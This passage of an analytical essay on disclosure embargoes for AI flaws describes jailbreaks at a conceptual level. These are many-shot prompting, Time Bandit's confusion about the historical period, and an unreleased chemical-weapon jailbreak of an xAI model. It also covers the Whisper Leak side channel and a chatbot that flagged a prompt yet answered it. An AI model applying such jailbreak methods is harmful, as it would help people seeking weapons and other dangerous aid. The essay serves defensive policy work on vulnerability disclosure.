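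Microsoft researchers found the flaw that involved the most vendors. Chatbots usually send their answers a few words at a time. The connection is encrypted, but someone watching it, such as an internet provider, can still see the size and timing of each piece of data. *Whisper Leak* (2025) showed that these patterns could reveal whether a conversation was about a chosen sensitive topic. The researchers notified 28 providers in June 2025 and delayed publication until November so that vendors could deploy protections. Microsoft announced the attack on 7 November.

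Some providers deployed protections between August and October, some declined to act, and others never replied. OpenAI and Microsoft began adding random-length filler to each piece of an answer to disguise its size. In a test on one Microsoft-hosted model, this lowered the attack's detection score from 97.5% to 92.9%, where 100% would mean perfect detection. The drop looks very small, but the researchers judged that the attack was probably no longer practical with current techniques. Neither of the two other defences they tested removed the leak entirely, and one typically doubled or tripled the amount of data sent.

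It made no sense to extend the embargo until all of the many vendors had finished, because some had decided not to work on a fix. The vendors that were willing got about five months, and by publication their customers were better protected than they had been in June. Customers of the providers that declined or kept silent learned of the risk only at publication.

### Jailbreaks published with partial protection

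Anthropic discovered that filling a very long prompt with examples of an assistant answering harmful questions could lead a model to answer one itself. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) reports that fine-tuning the model, a form of post-training, to refuse such prompts only increased the number of examples an attacker needed. Checking and modifying prompts before they reached the model was more effective, and in one case cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%.

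When Anthropic published the many-shot jailbreak on 2 April 2024, it had some protections on its own systems and was still developing others. Limiting the length of prompts would have prevented the jailbreak completely, but it would also have stopped users from working with long documents. Anthropic had briefed other AI developers before publishing but did not say when, so the length of the embargo is unknown.

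Anthropic gave several reasons for publishing. It hoped that publication would speed up work on a solution, and it had already shared the details privately with academics and competitors. The attack was simple enough that someone else would probably find it soon. Anthropic also thought that the models of the time did not yet pose truly catastrophic risks, but that later ones might. The failed training attempt strengthened the first reason, because Anthropic could not easily have justified a longer embargo by promising a retrained model. But Anthropic was both the finder and an affected vendor, so it could choose a date that suited its own repairs, and it did not say in its account how well protected the other developers were by then.

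CERT/CC, a coordinator with no product of its own to protect, has handled at least two reports about jailbreaks of major chatbots and published both fairly quickly. The first jailbreak, nicknamed Time Bandit, confused ChatGPT about which period of history a conversation was set in. Dave Kuszmar discovered it in November 2024 and turned to CERT/CC after failing to reach OpenAI directly, according to SC Media. CERT/CC notified OpenAI on 16 December and published on 30 January 2025, after the 45 days that are standard in its policy.

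CERT/CC's *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025) says that OpenAI had mitigated the flaw but doesn't explain how. In CERT/CC's tests, ChatGPT removed the analysts' prompt because it broke the rules, then answered it anyway. This suggests that one safeguard detected the attack while another part of the system still produced an answer, a fault that a vendor might correct without changing the weights. The version of the note that CERT/CC reissued in July 2026 still described the flaw only as mitigated.

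CERT/CC's other case involved two jailbreaks that worked on many companies' chatbots with almost identical wording. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) lists eight affected services for one and seven for the other. CERT/CC notified Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral and OpenAI on 6 March 2025, Meta on 18 March, and X (for Grok) on 8 April. It published on 25 April, which gave the first five companies 50 days, Meta 38 and X 17. A single publication date is practical when the same attack works everywhere, but it gives the least time to whichever vendor is notified last.

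The note does not make clear what those days achieved. It says that various vendors had provided statements and altered their services to prevent the jailbreak, but the only company statement it reproduces is from DeepSeek, which called the report a traditional jailbreak, not an architectural vulnerability, and promised to keep improving its protections. The note lists DeepSeek's chatbot among the affected services but gives the company's status for the first jailbreak as "not affected". This discrepancy probably reflects the old disagreement about what counts as a vulnerability more than any difference in how the chatbot behaved.

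In October 2025 Rich Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to xAI at the email address its bounty programme lists for problems with its models. He sent screenshots of several very harmful answers, including redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote on 3 August 2026 that the only response was an automated reply.

By then about ten months had passed. The essay revealed that the jailbreak existed but did not explain how it worked. xAI never discussed an embargo, and outsiders can't tell whether it fixed the flaw. A 90-day deadline would have expired in January 2026. Publishing the method then could have helped someone build a weapon, so Barton-Cooper had good reason to withhold it even though xAI had given him nothing in return.

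### The dates compared

The table lists these cases in order of publication. Where a source gives only the month of a report, the number of days is a range or an estimate.

| Case | Reported | Published | Days | Who chose the date | State of the flaw at publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT training data (Nasr and colleagues) | 30 August 2023 | 28 November 2023 | 90 | Finders | Known exploit blocked; memorised data remained |
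| Copying part of a model (Carlini and colleagues) | December 2023 | March 2024 | About 90 | Finders | Interface restricted; attack costlier but possible |
| Many-shot jailbreaking (Anthropic) | Date not given | 2 April 2024 | Unknown | Anthropic, as finder and vendor | Partly mitigated at Anthropic; other vendors unknown |
| Time Bandit (CERT/CC) | 16 December 2024 | 30 January 2025 | 45 | CERT/CC | Mitigated; method not stated |
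| Two jailbreaks of several chatbots (CERT/CC) | 6 March to 8 April 2025 | 25 April 2025 | 17 to 50 | CERT/CC | Some services altered; details not stated |
| EchoLeak (Goldman) | About January 2025 | 11 June 2025 | About 150 | Aim Security, which waited for the repair | Exploit fixed in the product; design weakness remained |
| Whisper Leak (*Whisper Leak*) | June 2025 | 7 November 2025 | 130 to 159 | Microsoft's researchers | Mitigated by some vendors; others declined or did not reply |
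| Memorised books (Ahmed and colleagues) | 9 September 2025 | January 2026 | At least 114; promised wait was 90 | Finders | Method still worked on some systems |
| Universal jailbreak of an xAI model (Barton-Cooper and Gleave) | October 2025 | Existence revealed 3 August 2026; method withheld | No agreed embargo | Finder | Unknown |

The finder or the coordinator set the end date of every embargo that had one, often before anyone knew what the repair would involve. Vendors could influence the date by asking for time or by making progress. Nasr's team and Ahmed's team both adopted 90 days because it was standard in software security, and Ahmed's team cites Project Zero for it. The length of their embargoes therefore reflects that convention more than the time it takes to repair a model.

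The table also can't show when most repairs were ready. If OpenAI blocked the ChatGPT exploit in the first week of September 2023, users gained little from the remaining eleven weeks or so of secrecy. If it did so only in late November, the deadline was barely long enough. The finders' timeline gives the dates of the report and the paper but not of the patch, and the same is true of both CERT/CC notes. Dates for individual repairs would be more useful than more examples of 90-day embargoes.

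### Whether retraining ever extended an embargo

None of these accounts describes an embargo being extended so that a vendor could retrain a model. The extra time was spent repairing a product in the EchoLeak case, and changing how services send their answers in the Whisper Leak case. When the problem was in the weights, as with the memorised training data and books, the finders did not wait for new weights before publishing. Ahmed and colleagues published some weeks after their 90-day period ended, but they do not indicate that a vendor had asked for more time.

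The Face ID flaw comes closest to a case where disclosure waited for retraining, because Apple changed the models themselves. But the talk that Wish Wu withdrew may have concerned a different flaw, and there is no public evidence that he or anyone else extended a deadline to give Apple time for training.

Some vendors may have retrained their models within the ordinary period, since a short round of post-training could well fit into 90 days. Nasr's team noted that OpenAI could stop their exploit by training the model to refuse the odd prompts, and OpenAI never said whether it did that or used a filter. The lack of extensions shows only that, in the cases we know about, nobody publicly gave retraining as a reason to wait longer.

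That may be partly because a finder who waited for the next model had little assurance that it would fix the flaw. Anthropic tried to train away many-shot jailbreaking but failed to stop it, and later researchers could still extract training data from ChatGPT with new attacks.

### The embargoes that nobody hears about

These cases are a poor guide to how long embargoes usually last, because they come mainly from people who were free to publish and had a reason to. Academics need papers, and security firms gain customers by announcing what they find. Finders who sign a confidentiality agreement may never be able to describe their cases. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that nine allowed public disclosure. A report made through one of the other three might leave no public trace, even if the vendor took a year to act on it.

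The table also leaves out very short embargoes. When someone posts a jailbreak straight to social media, the embargo is zero days, but that person is unlikely to write a paper with a disclosure timeline. Because the table lacks cases at both extremes, an average of its figures would mean very little.

Tests that developers arrange with outside organisations leave another gap in the record. In its account of its work with UK AISI, OpenAI groups the repairs by type, so outsiders can't tell when a particular jailbreak was fixed. When FAR.AI tests a model, the developer decides when to update the model's safeguards, so there may be no publication date to miss or extend.

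An embargo that is waiting for a new model would be especially easy to overlook. The public wouldn't know about it while it lasted, and if it ended with a quiet model update, the finder might never explain the delay, so we can't rule out such embargoes. We know more about finders who were free to publish. Researchers have known since at least 2023 that commercial chatbots can leak memorised text, and both teams that documented an embargo on such a leak published while the problem remained.

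## Why publication deadlines are fixed, and why they are getting shorter

Nasr's team and Ahmed's team took their 90-day deadlines from software security, where the case for a fixed date rests on four claims: vendors put off repairs when delay does them little harm; they work faster when they believe the publication date is firm; a single date for every vendor prevents favouritism and haggling; and people who rely on a product deserve to know about its flaws, including unrepaired ones. These claims differ in how well the evidence supports them and in how well they apply to AI models.

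### From 45 days to 90

On 3 October 2000, CERT/CC (2000) announced on Bugtraq, a mailing list about security flaws, that it would publish every vulnerability 45 days after the first report, even if no patch existed. The rule took effect six days later. Government Technology reported that CERT/CC would still not publish exploit code. CERT/CC described the policy as a balance between the public's need to know about vulnerabilities and vendors' need for time to respond. It did not present 45 days as an estimate of how long a repair takes. CERT/CC still uses 45 days as its default more than 25 years later.

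Project Zero, which Google founded in 2014, gave vendors twice as long. In 2021 it adopted the *90+30 policy*, which added time for users to install the patch. If a vendor released a patch within 90 days, Project Zero waited another 30 days after the release before publishing the details, so a patch on day 83 led to publication on day 113. If the vendor had no patch by day 90, Project Zero normally published that day.

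### Why vendors delay

Economists explain slow repairs by who pays for the repair and who suffers from the flaw. In *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, Arora, Telang and Xu (2008) modelled a body acting in the public interest, such as CERT/CC, that decides how long to keep a flaw secret, and a vendor that decides when to release its patch. They showed that vendors typically release patches later than would be best for society.

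A publication deadline can give a vendor a reason to repair a flaw sooner, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a secret flaw does $50,000 of damage a day because a few attackers know about it, and the vendor bears a tenth of that through lost business. Speeding up the repair would cost the vendor $10,000 for each day saved. Society would gain from the faster repair, but the vendor would spend $10,000 to avoid losing $5,000, so it waits. If publication would raise the damage to $300,000 a day, the vendor's share would be $30,000, which gives it a good reason to finish before the deadline.

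In the model, the public body shortens the secret period to make the vendor hurry, and sometimes the vendor releases its patch on the day of disclosure. Arora and colleagues found that a longer secret period does not always produce a better patch.

The deadline puts pressure on the vendor because publication would hurt its users. If the vendor misses it, other people bear $270,000 of the daily damage in the example. The threat is therefore most useful against a vendor that could finish the repair in time but would rather do something else, and much less useful against one that has nobody available to do the work.

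### Whether a deadline speeds up repairs

A later study, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), tested how vendors respond to publication. Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a company that ran a large vulnerability database. They estimated that once a flaw was public, the vendor's chance of releasing a patch at any given moment rose to nearly two and a half times its earlier level.

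Suppose a vendor has a 2% chance of releasing its patch on any given day while the flaw is secret. It would take 50 days on average to do so. Publication would raise the daily chance to nearly 5% and cut the average remaining time to a little over 20 days. The study also found that vendors patched severe flaws faster than minor ones, which suggests that they had some choice about how quickly to work.

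This is fairly good evidence that publicity speeds up repairs, but only indirect evidence that deadlines do. The estimate compares secret flaws with public ones, whereas a deadline is supposed to make the vendor hurry while the flaw is still secret. The data are also old, from a time when vendors and finders dealt with far fewer reports.

When Project Zero consulted the vendors it reports to most often, they warned that an aggressive deadline could lead engineers to fix the flaws it covers before more severe flaws reported by others. They also warned that a vendor with no hope of meeting the deadline might stop trying. Because of these objections, Silvanovich shortened Project Zero's deadline in stages.

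A deadline also has to be credible, and finders do not always keep to their own. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* disclosed that the company had not yet published some high- and critical-severity flaws it had reported to software maintainers more than 90 days earlier, past its own policy's deadline. It gave those maintainers 30 more days before it would publish. Waiting may well have spared some users from attacks, but a maintainer who saw the first deadline pass has less reason to believe the next one.

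### One date for every vendor

A uniform deadline protects the finder from accusations of favouritism. Project Zero belongs to Google, and many of the companies whose products it tests are Google's competitors. If Project Zero set a separate deadline for each flaw, a competitor given less time than another vendor could reasonably suspect a commercial motive.

A fixed deadline also saves work. Silvanovich writes that Project Zero often has to contact a vendor several times about one report to agree on whether the flaw has been fixed. Agreeing is especially difficult when the code runs on the vendor's servers, where outsiders can't inspect it, or when the vendor has temporarily switched off the faulty part instead of patching it. Project Zero now finds several vulnerabilities a week in products where it used to find a few a year, so these discussions have become hard to manage. Under its new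 policy, it will still track repairs and tell vendors if a fix is incomplete, but the publication date will not depend on whether the flaw has been fixed.

Severity will not affect the date either. Silvanovich argues that severity determines how much harm a flaw can do, but not how likely attackers are to find it. This is a good reason not to assume that minor flaws will stay secret longer, but a weaker reason to ignore severity altogether, because the harm from publishing too early also depends on what attackers can do with the flaw.

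CERT/CC has negotiated publication dates for years and kept 45 days as its default, which suggests that a deadline can last even when some dates are negotiated. Project Zero has made exceptions too, including for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in the design of computer processors. But CERT/CC has no competing products, so vendors have less reason to suspect its motives when it gives one of them more time.

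### What users gain from publication

Users can sometimes protect themselves before a patch exists by switching off the affected feature, disconnecting the device or moving to another product, but only if they know about the flaw. Arora, Telang and Xu extended their model to include users who can apply such workarounds, and found that the public body should then shorten the secret period further, because publication does more good. They also found that workarounds can raise the total cost to society, because the users who have them can leave those who don't worse off.

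The claim that users deserve to know is partly moral, so studies of patch times can't settle it. Someone might reasonably want to know that a product is unsafe even if all they can do is stop using it. Still, users seldom need a working exploit to decide whether to stop, and CERT/CC's refusal to publish exploits in 2000 shows that a finder can inform the public without giving attackers one.

### The changes of November 2026

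On 13 November 2026, Project Zero announced a new policy called "Full X", under which it will publish each vulnerability X days after reporting it, regardless of when the vendor releases a patch. X is 90 for now and will fall to 60 on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028. Project Zero has dropped the separate 30-day period for installing patches. It will still publish earlier if the vendor asks, and it has kept separate rules for flaws that attackers are already using.

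The table shows when the details would normally become public under each rule, counting from the day of the report.

| Vendor's patch | Old "90+30" rule | Full 90 (now) | Full 60 (February 2027) | Full 30 (January 2028) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 20 | Day 50 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30 |
| Day 47 | Day 77 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30 |
| Day 83 | Day 113 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30 |
| None within 104 days | Day 90 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30 |

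The current rule keeps the details of quickly repaired flaws secret for longer than the old one did, but the later steps are much stricter. A vendor that needs 83 days to patch a flaw would have met the old deadline with a week to spare. From 2028, the same vendor's users would face a public, unpatched flaw for 53 days.

On 16 November, Anthropic announced shorter publication deadlines for software flaws that it finds with its Claude models and reports to others. For reports made on or after 1 January 2027, the deadline falls from 90 days to 30 for critical and high-severity flaws, and to 45 for the rest. Anthropic will also try to bring in an outside coordinator if a maintainer has not replied after 15 days, instead of 30. The seven-day deadline for flaws that attackers are already exploiting stays the same.

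Both organisations give AI as the main reason. Silvanovich writes that language models have helped attackers find and exploit vulnerabilities faster, and have made it more likely that several people will find the same one. Anthropic makes a similar argument and adds that models can now help write fixes. In its view, a 90-day embargo made sense when people could expect a flaw to stay private for months, but they no longer can.

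An economic model supports the general direction of this argument. *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* describes a game between software vendors, their users and a hacker, in which a vendor discloses a flaw by releasing an update. Disclosure can be the best policy only when the hacker has a low cost of searching for a zero-day vulnerability, one the vendor has not yet patched. If the cost is high, an update may reveal a flaw the hacker would never have found. If AI makes the cost low, secrecy protects less. However, a low search cost does not guarantee that disclosure is the best policy, and the model does not determine whether the deadline should be 30 days or 60.

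Neither announcement gives a measured rate of rediscovery, which would help in choosing between those numbers. Anthropic says only that the rate is rising. Both organisations find many software flaws, so they are well placed to notice such a trend, but outsiders can't yet check its size.

They also disagree about what to do once a patch exists. Attackers can compare a program before and after a patch to find the flaw it fixed. Silvanovich thinks AI has made this so fast that withholding the details afterwards mostly gives users a false sense of secrecy. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* still generally delays full technical details until 30 days after a patch, down from 45, to give users time to install it. Silvanovich is probably right about capable attackers, but she concedes that treating attackers' delay as zero is an imperfect model.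 Withholding details for a month may still slow down people who would struggle to turn a patch into an attack.

### Repairs that lag behind reports

The new deadlines could be hard to meet. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard (2026) listed 5,087 flaws that Anthropic had reported to 680 open-source projects. Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of these reports, and Anthropic knew of patches for 629 of the flaws, or about 12%.

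That percentage overstates the delay. Some of the reports were only days old. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports to maintainers without an outside firm checking them first, so those may include false positives. Maintainers also decide not to fix some genuine bugs, for instance because an attacker could rarely reach the faulty code. And a maintainer may have released a patch without Anthropic noticing.

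An earlier count better shows how many reports outlast a 90-day deadline. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and maintainers had patched 97, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch* (2026). By 2 November, all 1,596 reports were more than five months old. Even if all the 629 patches had gone to those reports, 967 of them, or about 61%, would still have had no known patch. The real number was probably higher, because some patches must have gone to newer reports.

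At least 3,006 of the reports without a known patch in November had received a reply from a maintainer, so indifference doesn't explain most of the missing patches. The Decoder reports that several maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches, and that they were already dealing with many poor-quality reports written by AI. Repairing a serious bug took two weeks on average, but that figure probably covers only finished repairs, which would leave out bugs that no one had started to fix.

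A larger organisation can handle many reports quickly. After Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, confirmed a first bug reported by Anthropic, it asked for more and received over 100 reports. According to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026), Mozilla assigned several engineering teams to them, as it would for a security incident, and fixed most within weeks. Many open-source projects have no such teams.

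A 30-day deadline could work well for Mozilla but be unrealistic for a project that two volunteers run in their spare time. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, notes that the overdue flaws Anthropic had reported were still unfixed after a deadline three times as long. Small projects may benefit more from Anthropic's efforts to reduce the burden than from the deadline itself. Anthropic includes a suggested patch where it can, and agrees on a manageable pace with a project before sending it a large batch of reports.

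### Which arguments apply to a flaw in a model

Neither policy binds anyone who reports a flaw in an AI model. Project Zero's deadlines apply to vulnerabilities its own researchers report, and Anthropic's apply to software flaws Anthropic finds. Anthropic handles outside researchers' reports about its own products under a separate policy. Someone who discovers a jailbreak in Claude or Gemini has not agreed to publish after 30 days, and neither Anthropic nor Google has promised to fix it by then. The reasons behind the policies may still help that person choose a publication date.

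The economic argument about delay probably applies to model flaws, and may be even stronger for jailbreaks. The victims of a flaw in a photo program are usually the vendor's customers, who may complain or leave, whereas the victims of someone who uses a jailbreak to get help with a weapon may never have used the model. The vendor may therefore bear a smaller share of the harm than an ordinary software company would. Its customers might even prefer a slower repair, since a stricter classifier can block some of their harmless requests, as happened with Fable 5. Governments can increase the vendor's incentive to repair a flaw quickly. Anthropic repaired Fable 5 while export controls kept it offline, which was a much stronger incentive than the publication of a paper.

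How much a deadline speeds up a repair depends on which steps take the most time. Suppose a jailbreak report sits unread for five weeks, then the vendor's staff spend three days confirming it and ten days training and testing a classifier. A credible deadline could eliminate most of those five weeks. It might also persuade the vendor to put more people on the classifier. AI can help with that work too, as when Peng and colleagues used a language model to write imitations of an attack. The whole repair might then take two weeks instead of seven.

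A deadline would speed up the fix much less if the vendor planned to include it in a new model due in six months. The vendor could prepare the training data sooner, but training and testing would take about as long as before. Shortening the deadline from 90 days to 30 would mainly extend the time the flaw was public but unfixed, from about three months to five. The vendor would be in a similar position to the overloaded maintainers, except that hiring more people would not help as much.

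The deadline might instead change which repair the vendor chooses. A vendor facing publication in 30 days could add a filter now and retrain the model later. Users of a hosted model would usually be better off with this than with no fix for six months. But the vendor might build a filter that recognises only the prompts in the report, or one that blocks too many harmless requests, and then treat the flaw as fixed. Arora, Telang and Xu found that more time does not always improve a patch, which is somewhat reassuring, but they modelled software patches, so their finding is weak evidence about classifiers.

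There is a strong case for a single deadline for publishing AI model flaws, whether or not they have been repaired. The finder and the vendor may disagree about whether a filter is enough, and the finder can't check a claim that the repair must wait for the next model without seeing the vendor's training schedule. A single deadline avoids both disputes, but the same limit applies to a two-week classifier update and a six-month wait for new weights. That is easy to administer but may be hard to defend if the flaw is dangerous. For software, Anthropic avoids this problem by agreeing on a separate timeline when a flaw can't be fixed quickly, for example because the repair requires a change to an internet standard.

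The argument about patches is different for hosted models, because users have nothing to install. Attackers also have no patch to download and compare with the old version, although they can test how the model's answers have changed. The finder could therefore publish soon after a well-tested repair. With an open-weight model, delaying publication while users switch to the new version protects only people who run the model for honest purposes and are willing to replace it.

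Whether users deserve to know about a flaw depends on what they could do with the knowledge. People who learned in 2023 that ChatGPT could leak its training data could be more careful about training models on private text, and a company that learns its email assistant follows hidden instructions can switch the assistant off. This argument is weaker for publishing a jailbreak that helps someone build a weapon, because the people in danger can't do much to protect themselves and the method is most useful to an attacker. Companies that build products on the model might still want a warning, but a notice could tell them the flaw exists without including the prompt.

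## When longer secrecy protects users, and when it does not

A vendor may need months to change a model's weights, and a shorter deadline won't always make it faster. A finder might therefore consider keeping the flaw secret for much longer than usual. The argument for doing so has five premises:

1. The vendor can remove the flaw only by retraining the model.
2. No mitigation will protect people adequately in the meantime.
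3. Publication would help attackers more than it would help users.
4. Nobody else is likely to find the flaw soon.
5. The vendor will use the extra time to repair the flaw.

If all five are true, the finder should probably wait for the new weights. Each of them is open to a serious objection.

### Objections to the five premises

The finder usually has only the vendor's word that a flaw needs retraining, and a vendor that wants more time has a reason to say so. The vendor can address this doubt by describing the other fixes it tried and why they failed. A harder problem is that retraining may not remove the flaw, as Anthropic found with many-shot jailbreaking. If new weights would only make an attack somewhat harder, it is not obvious that the embargo should end when they are released. The claim that a flaw needs retraining is strongest for memorised text, which can stay in the weights until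 the vendor trains a model without it.

The second premise is often false for a hosted model, because the vendor can filter prompts, switch off a tool or withdraw the model. A fair defence of the premise is that some of these measures restrict users too much, as a strict limit on prompt length would have done in the many-shot case. But the vendor also loses business when it restricts its product, so the finder shouldn't rely only on the vendor to judge whether a measure is too restrictive.

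Attackers ignore most published software flaws, which counts against the third premise. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) reports that only about 1% of vulnerabilities from large non-Chinese firms were detected being exploited within 90 days of publication. The share is similar for flaws discovered with AI: Joos (2026), in *AI finds plenty of security flaws*, reports that attackers are known to have used 14 of the 1,061 counted in the first half of 2026. But these averages include many flaws that nobody would bother to attack, whereas a finder considering a long embargo presumably has a serious one. Earlier research cited in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* also found that disclosure increases attacks in the short run.

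The fourth premise is a prediction about people the finder can't observe. A scenario in *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems* (2023) stipulates that attackers will need at least nine months to find the flaw and a year to turn it into a weapon. Real finders rarely know anything so precise, but they can make a rough estimate from how hard the flaw was to find and how often other people have rediscovered similar ones.

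As for the fifth premise, extra time achieves nothing if the vendor never starts work. In the ten months after Rich Barton-Cooper's report, xAI sent only an automated reply. The finder has much better reason to wait if the vendor has scheduled a training run and chosen a test that the new weights must pass.

### An illustration with numbers

The fourth premise can hold even if rediscovery is possible. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, which concerns flaws that governments keep secret for their own use, raises the question of how long the first finder has before the risk of rediscovery becomes "intolerable". A simple calculation shows what the answer depends on, but it is only an illustration because nobody knows the right inputs for a real model flaw.

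Suppose attackers rediscover a secret flaw at a constant rate *r* per day. Let *h* be the daily harm once they know it, and *w* the part of that harm that users can avoid once someone warns them. After *D* days, the chance that attackers still don't know is e^(−rD). Another day of secrecy therefore causes an expected harm of (1 − e^(−rD))*h*. Publication informs attackers and users together, so it causes a daily harm of *h* − *w*. Waiting another day is better as long as

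e^(−rD) > *w*/*h*.

The best publication day is therefore ln(*h*/*w*)/*r*, or the day of the fix if that comes first. For example, if a warning would prevent half the harm, the finder should publish once there is a 50% chance that attackers already know about the flaw.

The table gives the best day to disclose the flaw if no fix arrives. Attackers have about a 4% chance of finding the flaw within 90 days at the lower rate and an 83% chance at the higher rate.

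| Share of the harm that a warning prevents (*w*/*h*) | Best day if *r* = 0.0005 | Best day if *r* = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4,605 | 115 |
| 0.5 | 1,386 | 35 |
| 0.9 | 211 | 5 |

The need for retraining does not by itself justify a long embargo. Repair time is not in the formula. It only limits how long the embargo can last, because there is no reason to keep the flaw secret once a fix has protected everyone. In the middle row, if rediscovery is fast, the finder should publish on day 35 whether retraining will take two months or two years. If rediscovery is slow, the finder should wait for the fix in both cases.

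Disclosing a flaw on the wrong day can add considerable harm. Suppose the daily harm is 100 units, a warning prevents half of it, and the new weights arrive on day 180. The expected harm up to that day, rounded, is as follows.

| Rate of rediscovery | Publish on day 30 | Publish on day 90 | Publish with the fix on day 180 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *r* = 0.0005 | 7,500 | 4,700 | 790 |
| *r* = 0.02 | 8,200 | 9,300 | 13,100 |

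The calculation so far treats the date of the fix as given, but a later deadline may delay the fix. Suppose the vendor could finish in 60 days if it hurried, but would take 180 if the finder allowed it. At the lower rate, a 60-day deadline that worked would reduce the expected harm from about 790 units to 90. If the vendor missed the deadline and still took 180 days, the harm would be about 6,100. The finder would need to be roughly 88% sure the deadline would work before choosing it over waiting. At the higher rate, the shorter deadline is better even if the vendor misses it.

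The formula also assumes that attackers who find a secret flaw do as much harm as all the attackers who could read about it after publication, which may make secrecy look less useful than it is. Suppose the few attackers who found the flaw themselves would do 20 units of harm a day, while publication would lead to 50 units a day even after users had protected themselves. Waiting for the fix would then be better at any rate of rediscovery. This could easily be true of a jailbreak that takes skill to discover but none to copy.

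### How often people rediscover software flaws

Two studies from 2017 produced very different estimates of how often separate parties independently find the same flaw. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined 2,679 serious vulnerabilities in Chrome, Android, Firefox and the encryption library OpenSSL, and found that at least two independent parties had reported 12.7% of them. The share ranged from 3.5% for OpenSSL to 21.9% for Android. Other people reported 6.9% of the Chrome flaws within a month of the first report and 10.2% within a year.

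Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the research organisation RAND studied a private stockpile of zero-day vulnerabilities. According to CyberScoop, they estimated that other people had found 0.87% of the vulnerabilities after 90 days, 5.7% after a year and 40% after 14 years. The one-year figure corresponds to an *r* of about 0.00016. At that rate, the best publication day in the middle row of the first table would be almost 12 years away.

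The results differ partly because the studies counted different things. Herr and his colleagues compared reports with one another, using popular products whose makers invite them. Ablon and Bogart compared a private collection with public information, and in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017) they caution that their results apply only to similar collections and that comparing several private ones would be better. Both methods miss an attacker who finds a flaw and tells nobody, even though an embargo is meant to allow time for a fix before that happens.

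Official records omit even some rediscoveries by well-meaning researchers. Two parties found Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL credited only one of them. Herr and colleagues point out that people have little reason to report a flaw after its patch appears, so flaws will seem to be rediscovered less often in products whose makers fix them quickly.

Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (*The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, 2023) dealt with this last problem by looking only at flaws that were still unpatched on a given day. They used more than 31,000 reports about Firefox and Chromium, the project behind Chrome. Rediscovery was most likely soon after the first report and then became less likely, so some flaws could stay hidden for a long time. A constant *r* is therefore only a rough assumption. The Chrome figures from 2017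 imply a rate of about 0.0024 a day in the first month and 0.0001 after that, although the second figure is probably too low because of the missing reports.

The rule still works when the rate changes, because the finder only has to compare the chance that attackers don't know about the flaw with the share of harm a warning would prevent. If Chrome's duplicate reports were a good guide to attackers, that chance would still be about 90% after a year. Waiting a year for new weights would then be worthwhile unless a warning could prevent more than 90% of the harm. So the older evidence generally supports the fourth premise.

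Ablon drew a more ambiguous lesson in a joint presentation, *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* (Herr, 2017). A low rediscovery rate may mean that flaws are hard to find, in which case secrecy is fairly safe. But it may also mean that flaws are so common that two people seldom find the same one. Removing one flaw then protects users only modestly, because attackers can use another.

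### Whether AI has raised the rate

Several people who receive flaw reports for widely used software think that rediscovery has become much more common. In a 2026 mailing-list discussion, *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Clemens Lang of Red Hat wrote that independent groups using language models were reporting the same flaws during embargoes. Greg Kroah-Hartman (2026), a senior Linux kernel developer, replied that the kernel's developers were seeing duplicates within a few days.

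The Linux kernel's guide to reporting flaws, *Security bugs*, now says to treat any bug found with AI assistance as public. According to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*, the guide explains that several researchers tend to find such bugs simultaneously, "often on the same day". In *Documentation*, a discussion of changes to the guide, one participant reported about one duplicate a day over the previous week. The same participant had also asked a language model running on a local computer to look for one class of bug, and it found a recently published one without any hint.

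These reports are good evidence that duplicates have become a burden, but they don't give a rate that could replace *r*. Bagnall (2026), who works on the file-sharing software Samba, estimated that people report "maybe a third" of its valid security bugs more than once. That may not be an increase. *Observations From an Online Security Competition and Its Implications on Crowdsourced Security* (2022) gives a duplicate rate of 30 to 40% for submissions to bug bounty programmes before these tools were common. If a third of Samba's bugs each had one duplicate, only a quarter of its valid reports would be duplicates. The more important change may be in timing, since a duplicate after two days leaves far less room for an embargo than one after six months.

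There is also evidence that two AI systems often find different flaws. In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, David and Gervais (2026) tested three models on six flaws linked to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. They gave each model the file that contained the flaw and three attempts to find it. Only 6 of the 54 attempts succeeded, and they found just two of the six flaws. GPT-5.5 found a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system in all three of its attempts, but no model found the flaw in OpenBSD, a related system.

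This is less reassuring than it looks. GPT-5.5's attempts cost about $3.40 each, so an attacker could afford hundreds, and stronger models have since come out. Results also depend on how people use a model. PentesterLab (2026) describes a test on an unpublished flaw in phpIPAM, a program for managing network addresses. Leading models found it inconsistently, but a local model that went through the code file by file found it every time. In August 2026, however, PentesterLab summarised an Anthropic experiment in which the vulnerabilities found by coordinated AI agents overlapped surprisingly little with those found by agents working separately.

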